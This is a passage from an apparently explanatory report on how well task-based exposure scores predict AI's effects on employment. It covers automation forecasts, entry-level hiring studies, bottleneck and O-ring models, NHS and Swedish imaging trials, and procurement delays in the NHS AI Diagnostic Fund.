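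The review also shows that occupations rarely collapse. Only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank by at least a quarter per decade between 1999 and 2018, which amounts to a 44% loss over 20 years. The review does not test any exposure score, because writers chose its 27 occupations as vivid examples. Its data on actual employment end in 2019, before chatbots.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, matched 70 occupations to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation. The occupations all had very high or very low scores on a measure of how well people use Microsoft's Copilot for the work. Between 2019 and 2024, average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones.

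These averages give every occupation equal weight, whatever its size. Fashion models, a small occupation that Frey and Osborne rated 98% likely to be automatable, grew by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average falls to about -6%, the same as the moderate-risk group. The 2013 probabilities therefore separated the safest occupations from the rest, but the study is descriptive and the period includes the pandemic. Under the Copilot measure, by contrast, total employment rose by 4% in the highest-scoring occupations and fell by about 1% in the lowest-scoring ones.

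The table compares the BLS review with the Chicago study for six occupations. The 2019 to 2024 figures exclude self-employed people, while the other two columns include them.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs, 2008–18 | BLS projection, 2019–29 | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | -51% | -14% | -51% |
| Forklift and similar truck operators | 0.93 | +1% | +3% | +28% |
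| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | +30% | +4% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32% | -2% | -7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +49% | +20% | -9% |
| Journalists | 0.07 | -28% | -11% | -6% |

Projections from past trends were also badly wrong. BLS expected strong growth in interpreters' employment, but it had fallen by 2024. Part of the gap may arise because the figures omit freelancers, who are common in translation, but a reversal after ten years of rapid growth is consistent with a delayed effect of technology.

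### Whether the 47% was a forecast

Frey and Osborne replied to critics in *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018). "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote. They had estimated which jobs machines could do, without setting a timetable. For comparison, they noted that over 40% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and under 2% do now. They also defended their 47% estimate against Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's 9% and a later OECD estimate of 14%. Arntz's team had used workers' sex, education and income as inputs, so two drivers doing the same job could get different risk estimates. Frey and Osborne also argued that firms simplify tasks to suit machines, so small differences between workers would not protect many jobs. Coelli and Borland reject the 47% but also see a problem with the 9%, because the survey behind it sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational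 groups.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper partly supports the reply. They wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would automate, and that they had left out factors including wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. But they also wrote that the high-risk jobs might be automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", and that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline". They expected computers to replace most transport and logistics workers in a first wave.

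Readers who announced that 47% of jobs would vanish therefore misused the study. The BLS review made the same mistake when it called the study a forecast of a 47% fall in jobs over 20 years. Readers who took the figure as an estimate of what machines could do by about 2033 read it as the paper describes it. The comparison with farming does not support that date, because the change in farming took a century. The 47% could prove right over a century and still be useless to a government planning for the next 20 years.

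Employment figures can never refute a claim about technical potential that gives no date. If most truck drivers still have jobs in 2040, firms may simply not have used the potential yet. The claim is weaker if well-funded firms with plenty of data try and fail to automate an occupation that the researchers labelled automatable. It is also weaker if machines become able to do tasks in a different order than the researchers expected. Frey and Osborne expected creative work to resist automation for decades, and gave writers a 0.04 probability of automation and editors 0.06. In the Chicago study, both are among the occupations with the highest Copilot scores, while roofers, to whom Frey and Osborne gave 0.90, are among the lowest.

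Roofers are weak evidence against the forecast, because a chatbot score does not measure what robots might do. Writers are a more serious problem for it. Frey and Osborne accepted that programs could already draw and compose music, but the main obstacle they saw was that people cannot state their creative values clearly enough to write them into a program. Broady and colleagues argue that generative AI has overcome that obstacle. A high Copilot score does not refute the 0.04 probability for writers, because that probability refers to automating the whole job, not helping with it. But the score does weaken Frey and Osborne's reason for expecting creative jobs to be safe for decades.

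### Vacancies and layoffs since ChatGPT

Newer studies use exposure scores designed for language models and compare employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) applies a difference-in-differences design to about 85 American occupational groups. It measures exposure with the β score of Eloundou and colleagues, uses its own survey to convert that score into predicted AI adoption, and tests whether vacancies and job losses changed more in groups with higher predicted adoption.

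Job postings and unemployment showed no statistically significant change. For each extra 10 percentage points of predicted adoption, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations (standard error 2.7), and the monthly share of workers who became unemployed rose by 0.14 points (standard error 0.12).

These results rule out mass displacement but not smaller effects that would still matter. Job postings could have fallen by up to about 8% for each 10 points of adoption. The flow into unemployment could have risen by up to 0.37 points, about a third of its usual 1.1% a month. The postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025, so the study provides little evidence about newer AI systems.

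When Hartley and colleagues replaced the β score with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, they did find an effect: postings fell by a statistically significant 11% for each 10 points of adoption. They give this result less weight because firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, in which case heavy use would be a consequence of weak hiring. The objection is reasonable, but they have no way to confirm it in this study, and the choice of score has again changed the result.

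Research elsewhere also finds little overall effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and total employment. A Finnish study of population records found that effects on pay and employment were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

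### Weaker hiring of young workers

The strongest evidence of an effect concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It finds no economy-wide displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

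The 19% shortfall is relative to young people's employment in less exposed jobs. If that employment had grown by 10%, young people's employment in exposed jobs would have fallen by about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). If less exposed jobs had grown faster, more of the gap would be growth that young people in exposed jobs missed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in their November 2025 version a 16% relative decline after removing firm-wide changes. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than assisting the worker. The two percentages may not measure exactly the same thing, but they report in the 2026 revision that the gap has widened steadily since August 2025. A widening gap is more consistent with an effect of AI than with a one-off shock, since AI use also grew over that period.

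*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests the payroll result in an American household survey by tracking how young people move between jobs. Before the change, 2.65% of young people without work moved into the most exposed fifth of occupations in each period. That rate then rose by 0.03 percentage points relative to people aged 30 to 49, with a standard error of 0.40. The survey is so small that it could miss a fall of more than a quarter in young people's entry into these jobs, so it neither supports nor contradicts the payroll result.

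The payroll result may also have causes other than AI. Timing is one problem, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) indicates. Ogut and Yin's estimates, described earlier, changed sign when they left out the pandemic years. Many American firms hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment as a whole but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs.

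### The same decline on both sides of the Atlantic

If AI caused the decline, the size of the decline should vary with how much each country uses AI. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, compares large firms in the United States and the European Union. It uses about 21 million US and 9 million EU job records from January 2021 to October 2025, drawn from online CVs and similar sources. It compares more and less exposed occupations within the same firm in the same month, so a bad year for a whole company cannot produce the result. One co-author, Yossi Sheffi, also worked on the exposure index by Mouchel and colleagues.

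| Change in employment by October 2025, most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level staff | -3.1% | -3.2% |
| Junior staff | -5.3% | -4.0% |

All four declines are statistically significant and similar in the two regions. In a sample of 800 firms, however, senior roles in more exposed occupations grew in Europe but not in the United States.

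The similar declines are surprising because AI use differs so much between the two regions. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, Americans spent more than three times the share of their working hours using AI that people in Germany, France or Italy did. If use drove the decline, Europe's should be much smaller. A common cause, such as the end of the boom that followed the pandemic, may have reduced junior hiring in both regions. Multinational firms may also set one hiring policy for all their offices, or managers may have stopped hiring juniors in anticipation of AI rather than in response to its use. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

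The study's measure of exposure is another weakness. Bagnoli and colleagues tried three measures on the 30 firms in the Dow Jones index and kept the one for which job losses rose most consistently with exposure. With the 2023 scores, junior employment in these firms fell by about 5% in the least exposed fifth of occupations and 9% in the most exposed. With the chosen measure, the figures were 2% and 12%. Choosing a measure because it fits the outcome makes the link look stronger than it is. The chosen measure relies on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks, and journalists may write more about jobs that are already shrinking. The study also gives European workers scores built from American task lists.

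Evidence from Britain on young workers is similar. A 2025 study by Bouke Klein Teeselink found that firms with high exposure to AI cut junior positions, mainly by hiring fewer people, so most of the decline would not appear in layoff data.

### Delay, extra demand or a bad forecast

The link between AI exposure and total employment is weak so far, for at least three possible reasons. Firms may not have used AI enough yet. They may have used it and met growing demand with the staff they had. Or the exposure scores may describe time savings that don't exist. Employment figures alone can't distinguish these explanations, but other data would.

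| Explanation | AI use (*a*) | Hours per unit of output | Amount of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Low but rising | Little changed so far | Little changed so far |
| Offsetting demand | High | Falling | Rising |
| Bad forecast | High, or low even where staff have good tools | Little changed | Little changed |

Delay alone can explain the weak overall link. American workers reported in early 2026 that AI saved them 2.3% of all working time. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, total employment would have fallen by 2.3%. According to BLS, about half of American jobs in 1999 were in occupations that grew or shrank by up to 10% a decade over the next 19 years, so a 2.3% change would be easy to miss.

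Even a saving that small could sharply reduce young people's employment. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, and its employers need 2% fewer staff. If employers make the whole cut by hiring fewer beginners instead of laying people off, employment in that age group falls by 20%. The null results for the whole workforce and the 19% gap for young workers could then both be right. To check this, researchers would need data on AI use and hiring by age from the same firms. If AI is the cause, junior hiring should fall earlier and further in the firms that use it most than in other firms in the same industry.

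In financial advice, higher demand seems to have offset the labor saved by automation. BLS notes that automated advice software has existed since the early 2000s and may have widened the market by making advice cheaper. Employment of personal financial advisers grew by about 30% in each of the two periods in the table above, but it could have grown just as much if the software had saved advisers no time. Data on clients per adviser would help distinguish the two explanations, because that number should rise if the software saves time. Tax-funded hospitals often charge patients nothing, so lower prices can't bring in more of them. If automation saved staff time there, the hospital would treat more patients per staff hour or shorten its waiting list, with no change in the number of staff.

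To identify a bad forecast, researchers need to measure how long a task takes with and without AI, among workers who have had the tool long enough to learn it. If a hospital gives its secretaries a good tool and training, and letters still take just as long, the forecast's score for that task was wrong in that hospital, and waiting longer won't correct it. If letters take half as long but few secretaries have the tool, the score may be right and only the forecast date wrong.

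## Coordination: when a faster task does not make a faster service

If a hospital's secretaries type letters in half the time, the hospital saves hours of work, but patients may not get their results any sooner. The conversion rate, k, in the formula accounts for this difference. Two large trials of AI in medical imaging, in England and Sweden, offer evidence on when a faster task improves the service.

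### The case against separability

Adding up the hours saved on each task assumes separability, that a faster task brings its full benefit whatever happens to the others. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. A service finishes a case only when it has completed every step.
2. AI speeds up some steps and leaves the rest as slow as before.
3. The staff, machines and appointment slots freed at the faster steps can't easily move to the slower ones.
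4. The slower steps therefore determine how many cases the service finishes, and time saved elsewhere adds little.

Diagnosis, benefit claims and planning applications are not complete until every step is done. Much office work has fewer steps that depend on each other. A manager who answers email faster can spend the time saved on next year's budget, and neither task has to wait for the other. How many steps AI leaves slow depends on the technology, so that part of the argument may weaken as AI improves. Most of the disagreement is about whether staff can use the time they save for other work, which depends on how their employer organises them.

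### How much one faster step can add

An invented clinic has three teams, each just able to handle 60 patients a day.

| Step | Staff hours a day | Minutes per patient | Patients the team can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on X-rays | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Scanning | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Appointments | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If H is a team's daily hours and t is the time it needs per patient, and nobody can do another team's work, the clinic's output is:

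patients a day = the smallest of H₁/t₁, H₂/t₂ and H₃/t₃

Economists call this kind of production Leontief. Suppose AI halves the time to report on an X-ray. The reporting team could now handle 120 patients a day, but the clinic still sees 60, so the 10 staff hours saved each day produce no extra output.

Now suppose that everyone can do every job. Each patient takes 110 minutes of staff time before the change and 100 minutes after it, so the same 110 hours cover 66 patients, a gain of 10%. The general rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

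speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/r)

Here p is the share of total time that the step takes, and r is how many times faster it becomes. Reporting takes 18% of the time (20 of 110 minutes) and becomes twice as fast, so the overall speed-up is 1.10. Even if AI reported every X-ray instantly, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − p), or 1.22.

For a clinic that wants to see more patients, k is therefore 0 if staff can't change jobs and 1 if they can. If the clinic wants lower costs, it could instead employ reporters for 10 fewer hours a day. Then k would be 1 even though no patient is seen sooner. Forecasters should state whether k measures savings in money or in waiting time, because the same saved hours can fully reduce costs without shortening waits.

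Output does rise when AI speeds up the step that is holding up the others. Suppose the appointments team could handle only 50 patients, and AI halved the length of an appointment. That team could then see 100 patients, but the clinic's output would rise only from 50 to 60, because the other two teams could each handle only 60.

### When mistakes in one task spoil the others

So far, we have treated each step as either done or not done. In many jobs, how well people do each step also matters, because a careless step can ruin good work elsewhere. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so if one is near zero, so is the value of the whole.

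Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If quality at two hours is 1, output, the product of the four qualities, is also 1. If a machine does one task at quality 1, the worker can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the others. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33³, or about 2.4. If the tasks were separable, output would rise only to 1.33, because the machine saves a quarter of the worker's day. But if the machine's quality is only 0.4, output falls to 0.95, and the worker would do better without it.

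The example overstates the likely gain, since few people do a task twice as well by spending twice as long on it. But it shows that dependence between tasks can raise the benefit of automation as well as reduce it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude from a model, not from employment data, that exposure indices that add up task scores will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

The model also implies that automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so firms may adopt no tools for a while and then several at once. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies this to a job that AI does almost entirely. The remaining tenth may become more valuable and fill the worker's day, or employers may need fewer people. The outcome depends on demand and on whether the remaining tasks determine the quality of the service. Gans still regards exposure scores as the right place to start.

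### Why the order of the steps matters

O\*NET lists an occupation's tasks but does not record their order. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that the order affects how much work people hand to AI. Checking AI's output takes time, and a worker who hands over several steps in a row (a "chain") may need to check only the last result.

One of their examples has four steps, two fairly easy for AI and two hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand. With AI, each attempt takes 6 minutes, including instructing the AI and checking its answer, and succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes per attempt with AI, which succeeds only 30% of the time. The worker repeats each attempt until it succeeds, so with AI an easy step takes 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes on average and a hard one takes 3.5/0.3 = 11.7. Both are slower than working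 by hand, so if the easy and hard steps alternate, the worker does all four by hand in 28 minutes.

If the two easy steps are next to each other, the worker can give both to the AI and check once. The AI gets both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the pair takes 6/0.49 = 12.2 minutes instead of 16. The whole job now takes about 24 minutes. An exposure score would be the same for both versions of the job, because it doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

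Chains can also save time by including steps that a person does better. In another of the paper's examples, a hard step lies between two steps that AI does reliably. Giving each step to the person or the AI, whichever does it faster, takes 35.4 units of time, and giving all three to the AI takes 15.6.

Better AI may therefore have little effect at first and then a sudden one. In the four-step example, when the easy steps are next to each other, nothing changes until the AI's success rate on them reaches about 61%, the point at which the chain becomes worth using. When the easy steps alternate with the others, the rate has to reach 75%. A forecaster who measured the savings just below one of these thresholds would conclude that better AI does not help.

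Demirer and colleagues then looked for chains in real work. For one dataset, they asked a language model to put each occupation's O\*NET tasks in order. For the other, they used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, for which practitioners had already documented the sequence. They measured exposure with the 2023 human labels and actual use with records of Claude conversations.

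In both datasets, the steps that people gave to AI were adjacent more often than chance would produce, but the runs were short, averaging 1.45 steps for occupations and 1.16 for business processes. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI use was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely when a neighbouring task also used AI. Occupations and business processes with scattered exposed steps should therefore use AI less than those with the same share of exposed steps in clusters. Demirer and colleagues found this clearly for business processes. For occupations, the estimates were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from zero.

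This evidence is weaker than the theory. The Claude records have the sorting problem described earlier, and a program that matches chats to tasks by their wording might assign chats to several similar tasks in a row. For the business processes, Demirer and colleagues also had to give each step the label of the O\*NET task with the closest wording, which left only 4% of steps marked as done with AI. But the model assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step, which would not be true if a hospital requires a clinician to approve each stage.

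If they are right, separability fails for adoption as well as for conversion. The factor a for a task then depends partly on the tasks before and after it, so an adoption rate from one workplace may not hold in another that does the same tasks in a different order.

### LungIMPACT: a faster report and the same wait for a diagnosis

The clearest test of whether a faster step speeds up a whole service comes from the NHS. Under national guidance in England, a patient with a suspicious chest X-ray should have a CT scan, a more detailed X-ray, within 72 hours and preferably on the same day. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI could help hospitals meet this target. The trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 X-rays that family doctors requested from five NHS trusts, the organisations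 that run hospitals, between July 2023 and December 2024.

Throughout the trial, a program called qXR marked possible abnormalities on every X-ray, and the staff who wrote the reports could see its marks. The researchers varied only the order in which staff reported on the X-rays. On randomly chosen days, the program also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report on those first. According to the trial's entry in ISRCTN, a register of clinical studies, patients on those days might be asked to wait while staff checked the result, and might have a CT scan the same day.

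The trial therefore measured waiting time, not staff time. An alert changes the order in which people read X-rays, but not how fast they read them. The table shows the median time from X-ray to each later stage.

| Time from X-ray to | Patients without alerts | Median without alerts | Patients with alerts | Median with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 44,078 | 47.0 hours | 42,814 | 34.1 hours |
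| Urgent cancer referral | 1,284 | 15 days | 1,215 | 14 days |
| CT scan, for any reason | 6,673 | 53 days | 6,674 | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 1,314 | 8 days | 1,452 | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 289 | 46 days | 269 | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 200 | 72.5 days | 200 | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time is statistically significant. Reports came 13 hours sooner, about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. Even if staff had reported every X-ray instantly, they would have saved only 47 hours, or about 4%.

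These percentages are rough because each median covers different patients, so subtracting one median from another doesn't give the length of a stage. The reporting time covers nearly everyone in the trial, and the time to diagnosis covers the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer. Alerts probably sped up the reports on those people's X-rays by more than 13 hours, since most of their X-rays looked abnormal and would have moved up the queue. The typical wait for a CT scan was longer than the wait for a diagnosis, although the scan normally comes first, because the 53 days include patients who were scanned months later for unrelated reasons.

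The trial can't rule out a modest gain. The 95% confidence interval for the time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. Woznitza and colleagues designed the trial to detect a reduction of 10 days, so it could not have detected one of half a day. It could have detected a larger effect, in which faster reports led to same-day scans, but that did not happen. Hospitals did 88 same-day scans with alerts and 84 without. They met the 72-hour standard for 241 scans with alerts and 236 without, out of more than 13,000 scans.

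The researchers had good reason to hope for more. In an earlier randomised trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a CT scan if they needed one. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Only 49 patients had cancer, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a faster report alone could not save anywhere near a month. Most of the saving must have come from what staff did next, while the patient was still in the building.

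Nick Woznitza, who led both trials, draws the same conclusion in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran LungIMPACT. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said, listing telling the patient, booking the scan, finding a clinic slot and holding the specialists' meeting. The median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days in April 2025, but a shortage of scanners can't be the whole explanation, because Woznitza and colleagues say the earlier trial had its effect under similar constraints. In LungIMPACT, local rules allowed staff to act immediately on an X-ray in both arms, but nothing required them to act on an alert.

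Two smaller British studies of AI for chest X-rays did report shorter waits, but both hospitals had also reorganised their services. In one, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after the hospital added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the AI.

LungIMPACT also suggests that AI could help by flagging abnormalities that human readers miss. In 53 of the 558 cancer cases, the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human reader reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found something. Acting on more of the AI's marks might have led to diagnoses weeks earlier for some of them. It would also have created a lot of work, since experts found nothing to act on in 21,511 of the 26,505 disagreements they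 reviewed. A task-based forecast that counts only minutes saved would miss both the earlier diagnoses and the extra work.

### The Swedish trial, which changed who reads what

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI risk score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. According to Springer Medicine, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

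The interim results, covering about 80,000 women, showed 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44%. That was about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. In the full trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, also a 44% reduction.

Almost all of this saving came from the new rule. If the hospitals had still required two radiologists to read every mammogram, both with the same AI marks, the number of readings would not have changed, even if each one took less time. The AI made it safe to drop most second readings, but the hospitals had to decide to drop them.

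The final results support that decision. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, with the same rate of false alarms. The main safety measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that AI reduces interval cancers, but it does rule out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

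| Trial | What AI or staff did differently | Change in the targeted step | Change in the wider result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LungIMPACT | AI alerted staff to suspicious X-rays | Reports 13 hours sooner | No significant change in time to diagnosis |
| The 2022 chest X-ray trial | Radiographers reported immediately and sent patients for same-day scans | Immediate reports | Time to diagnosis roughly halved |
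| Swedish mammography trial | AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram | 44% fewer readings | More cancers found, with no more false alarms |

The two AI trials measured different things, so the Swedish result doesn't show that AI is better at mammograms than at chest X-rays. A hospital saves reading hours as soon as its radiologists read fewer scans, even if no other department speeds up. If the Swedish researchers had measured how long women with cancer waited for treatment, they might have found as little change as in England.

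### From fewer readings to a radiologist's whole week

A 44% cut in readings reduces radiologists' total work by less than 44%, because reading mammograms is only part of their job. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated the saving for Norway, which also uses two readers. They collected staffing figures from all 16 of the country's breast centres, which had 70.7 full-time radiologist posts in 2024. Reading screening mammograms took 6.5 of those posts, or 9%. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that, or 4.5% of radiologists' time.

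Even that is probably an overestimate, because Hovda and colleagues assumed one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work, while the centres' own records showed an average of 41 seconds. The figure is small because breast radiologists spend most of their time on other work, such as examining patients with symptoms, which makes s small in the formula.

The saving also depends on how many women return for further tests because their mammograms look suspicious. These tests take a radiologist about an hour per woman, as long as 60 readings. In Norway, 3.2% of women return. If AI raised that to 5.5%, the extra tests would take 4.6 posts, more than the 3.3 that AI saved on reading. The Swedish interim results make such a rise unlikely, since 861 women returned for tests with AI and 817 without, an increase of about 5%. The same increase in Norway would take up roughly 0.3 posts, reducing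 the saving from 3.3 posts to about 3.

Whether those 3 posts lead to better care depends on how the radiologists use the hours they saved. The Swedish researchers counted readings, cancers and recalls, but did not track those hours. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, so hospitals probably have other work waiting for them. Where they do, k for this task should be close to 1.

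### When task savings add up

Some economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, the slow steps that hold back the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) traces much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to this point. Its main example is the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), which projects an output gain of about 4% by 2040.

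The optimists' best reply is that AI could speed up the slow steps too. In LungIMPACT, the AI only flagged X-rays. A newer AI agent could also contact the patient, find a slot for the scan and prepare the referral, which would remove some of the delays that Woznitza describes. It could not add a scanner or a clinician to read the results. How much an agent would help a particular service therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from administrative work and how much from a shortage of people and equipment. A hospital can find out by recording how long patients wait at each stage and why.

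Until such records exist, a forecaster can choose a value for k by asking how the work is organised.

| How the work is organised | What happens to the saved time | Reasonable k |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do many independent tasks and have a backlog | They move on to the next task | Near 1 |
| The faster step was holding up the others | Output rises until another step becomes the limit | High at first, then falling |
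| Another step is the limit, and staff can't move to it | The time goes into slack or more careful work | Near 0 for output, higher for cost if the employer cuts hours |
| The employer removes a check or a second reader | The hours are free at once | Near 1 for cost, and for output only if there is other work to do |

The Swedish saving would not carry over to every country because it depends on starting with two radiologists per mammogram, which is standard in most European screening programmes. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there would be no second reading for the AI to remove, even if it were just as accurate.

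## Rules, purchasing and old computer systems

Before workers in a public body can decide whether to use an AI tool, the law has to permit its use, and the organisation has to buy it, connect it to its computers and train people to use it. These steps limit the factor *a*, and they are why a tool that works well in one hospital may be unavailable in the next.

### What an organisation has to settle first

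The table lists the main obstacles and what a task list such as O\*NET can record about each.

| Obstacle | What the organisation has to settle | What a task description can record |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Whether software may do the task, and whether a person has to approve the result | That a licensed professional does the task in the United States, but not the rule elsewhere |
| Liability | Who answers for a mistake | How serious a mistake would be |
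| Data protection | Whether the supplier may process the records | That the task involves personal records |
| Purchasing | Which product to buy, with whose money and signature | Nothing |
| Connection | Whether the tool works with the organisation's own software | The kinds of software common in the job, but not the system in a particular building |
| Staff time | Who will install, test and teach the tool | Nothing, because this work belongs to other people's jobs |

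If the law forbids software from doing a task, *a* is 0. If the law requires a person to check every result, staff can still use the tool, but *g* is smaller. Purchasing, data protection and connecting the tool to old systems mainly delay the rise in *a*. The formula has no term for the hours that staff spend installing and testing a tool, so a forecaster has to subtract them from the hours saved.

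### The NHS AI Diagnostic Fund

England's AI Diagnostic Fund shows how long these steps can take even when the money is available. NHS England, the health service's national body, launched the fund in 2023 to help hospitals read chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, an evaluation by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, describes the fund's history. The fund gave £21 million to 12 regional groups of hospitals, called imaging networks, which included 66 of England's 124 acute trusts.

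The programme dealt with some of the obstacles in advance. It supplied the money and let companies bid only after they had shown that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cyber security. NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The table shows what happened in the three networks that the evaluators studied most closely.

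| | Plan | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | November 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| Tools went live | From December 2023 | September to December 2024 | July to December 2024 | January 2025 |

The plan allowed one month between signing a contract and starting to use the tool, but in these networks it took two to nine months. The first sites in the whole programme went live in May 2024. The tools were in use in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

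A forecast that set *a* to 1 from the planned start would have been far too high. If all 66 trusts had started in December 2023, they would have had a combined 1,188 months of use by June 2025 (66 × 18). If the number of trusts rose steadily between the known dates, they actually had about 300, a quarter of that total. NHS England never planned for every trust to start at once, so this comparison measures the error in the forecast, not the programme's failure.

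### Why the programme ran late

The evaluators came mainly from University College London, the University of Cambridge and the Nuffield Trust, a health research organisation. Between March and September 2024 they interviewed 51 people from networks, trusts and AI suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They studied ten of the 12 networks, and six trusts in more detail.

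They organised their findings with the NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). Trisha Greenhalgh and co-authors published it in 2017 to explain why so many health technologies fail to become routine. It covers seven areas: the illness, the technology, its value, the people who have to adopt it, the organisation, the wider system, and how all of these change over time. Users judge how complex a project is in each area and expect trouble when several are complex at once. NASSS doesn't produce a score or a date, so it can't replace an exposure score, but it covers most of what a task list leaves out.

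| NASSS area | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Technology | Most networks had to connect the tool to each trust's systems separately |
| Value | Seven networks struggled to supply the data needed to measure the benefits |
| Staff | Some people choosing a tool doubted that they knew enough about AI to compare the bids |
| Patients | Four networks planned posters, leaflets or social media posts, and two had no plans to tell patients |
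| Organisation | Each trust had its own approval forms and meetings |
| Wider system | Pressure on hospitals prompted the programme, but also left staff little time for it |

Purchasing caused much of the delay. Each network received between four and nine bids, some with so much technical material that panel members feared missing important details. Losing suppliers sent queries, complained of bias and in some cases brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so some chose one trust to sign for all, while in others each trust signed its own.

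The choice of product also matters, because products for the same job give different results. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a 2026 comparison by Maiter and co-authors in which commercial chest X-ray tools often flagged different patients. In the networks that Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied, 16 suppliers bid and two won contracts. An exposure score for reading X-rays applies to the task in general, so it doesn't reflect the strengths and weaknesses of the product a hospital bought.

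After signing, the trusts had to connect the tool to the software that manages radiology appointments and reports, and to the archive that stores the images. One network had already given all its trusts the same systems, so it could do much of this work once. Another decided to move its trusts to a shared image archive at the same time, which should help with future tools but delayed this one. In Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study*, Naomi Fulop, the evaluation's senior author, describes the NHS as "hundreds of organisations with different clinical requirements and different IT systems".

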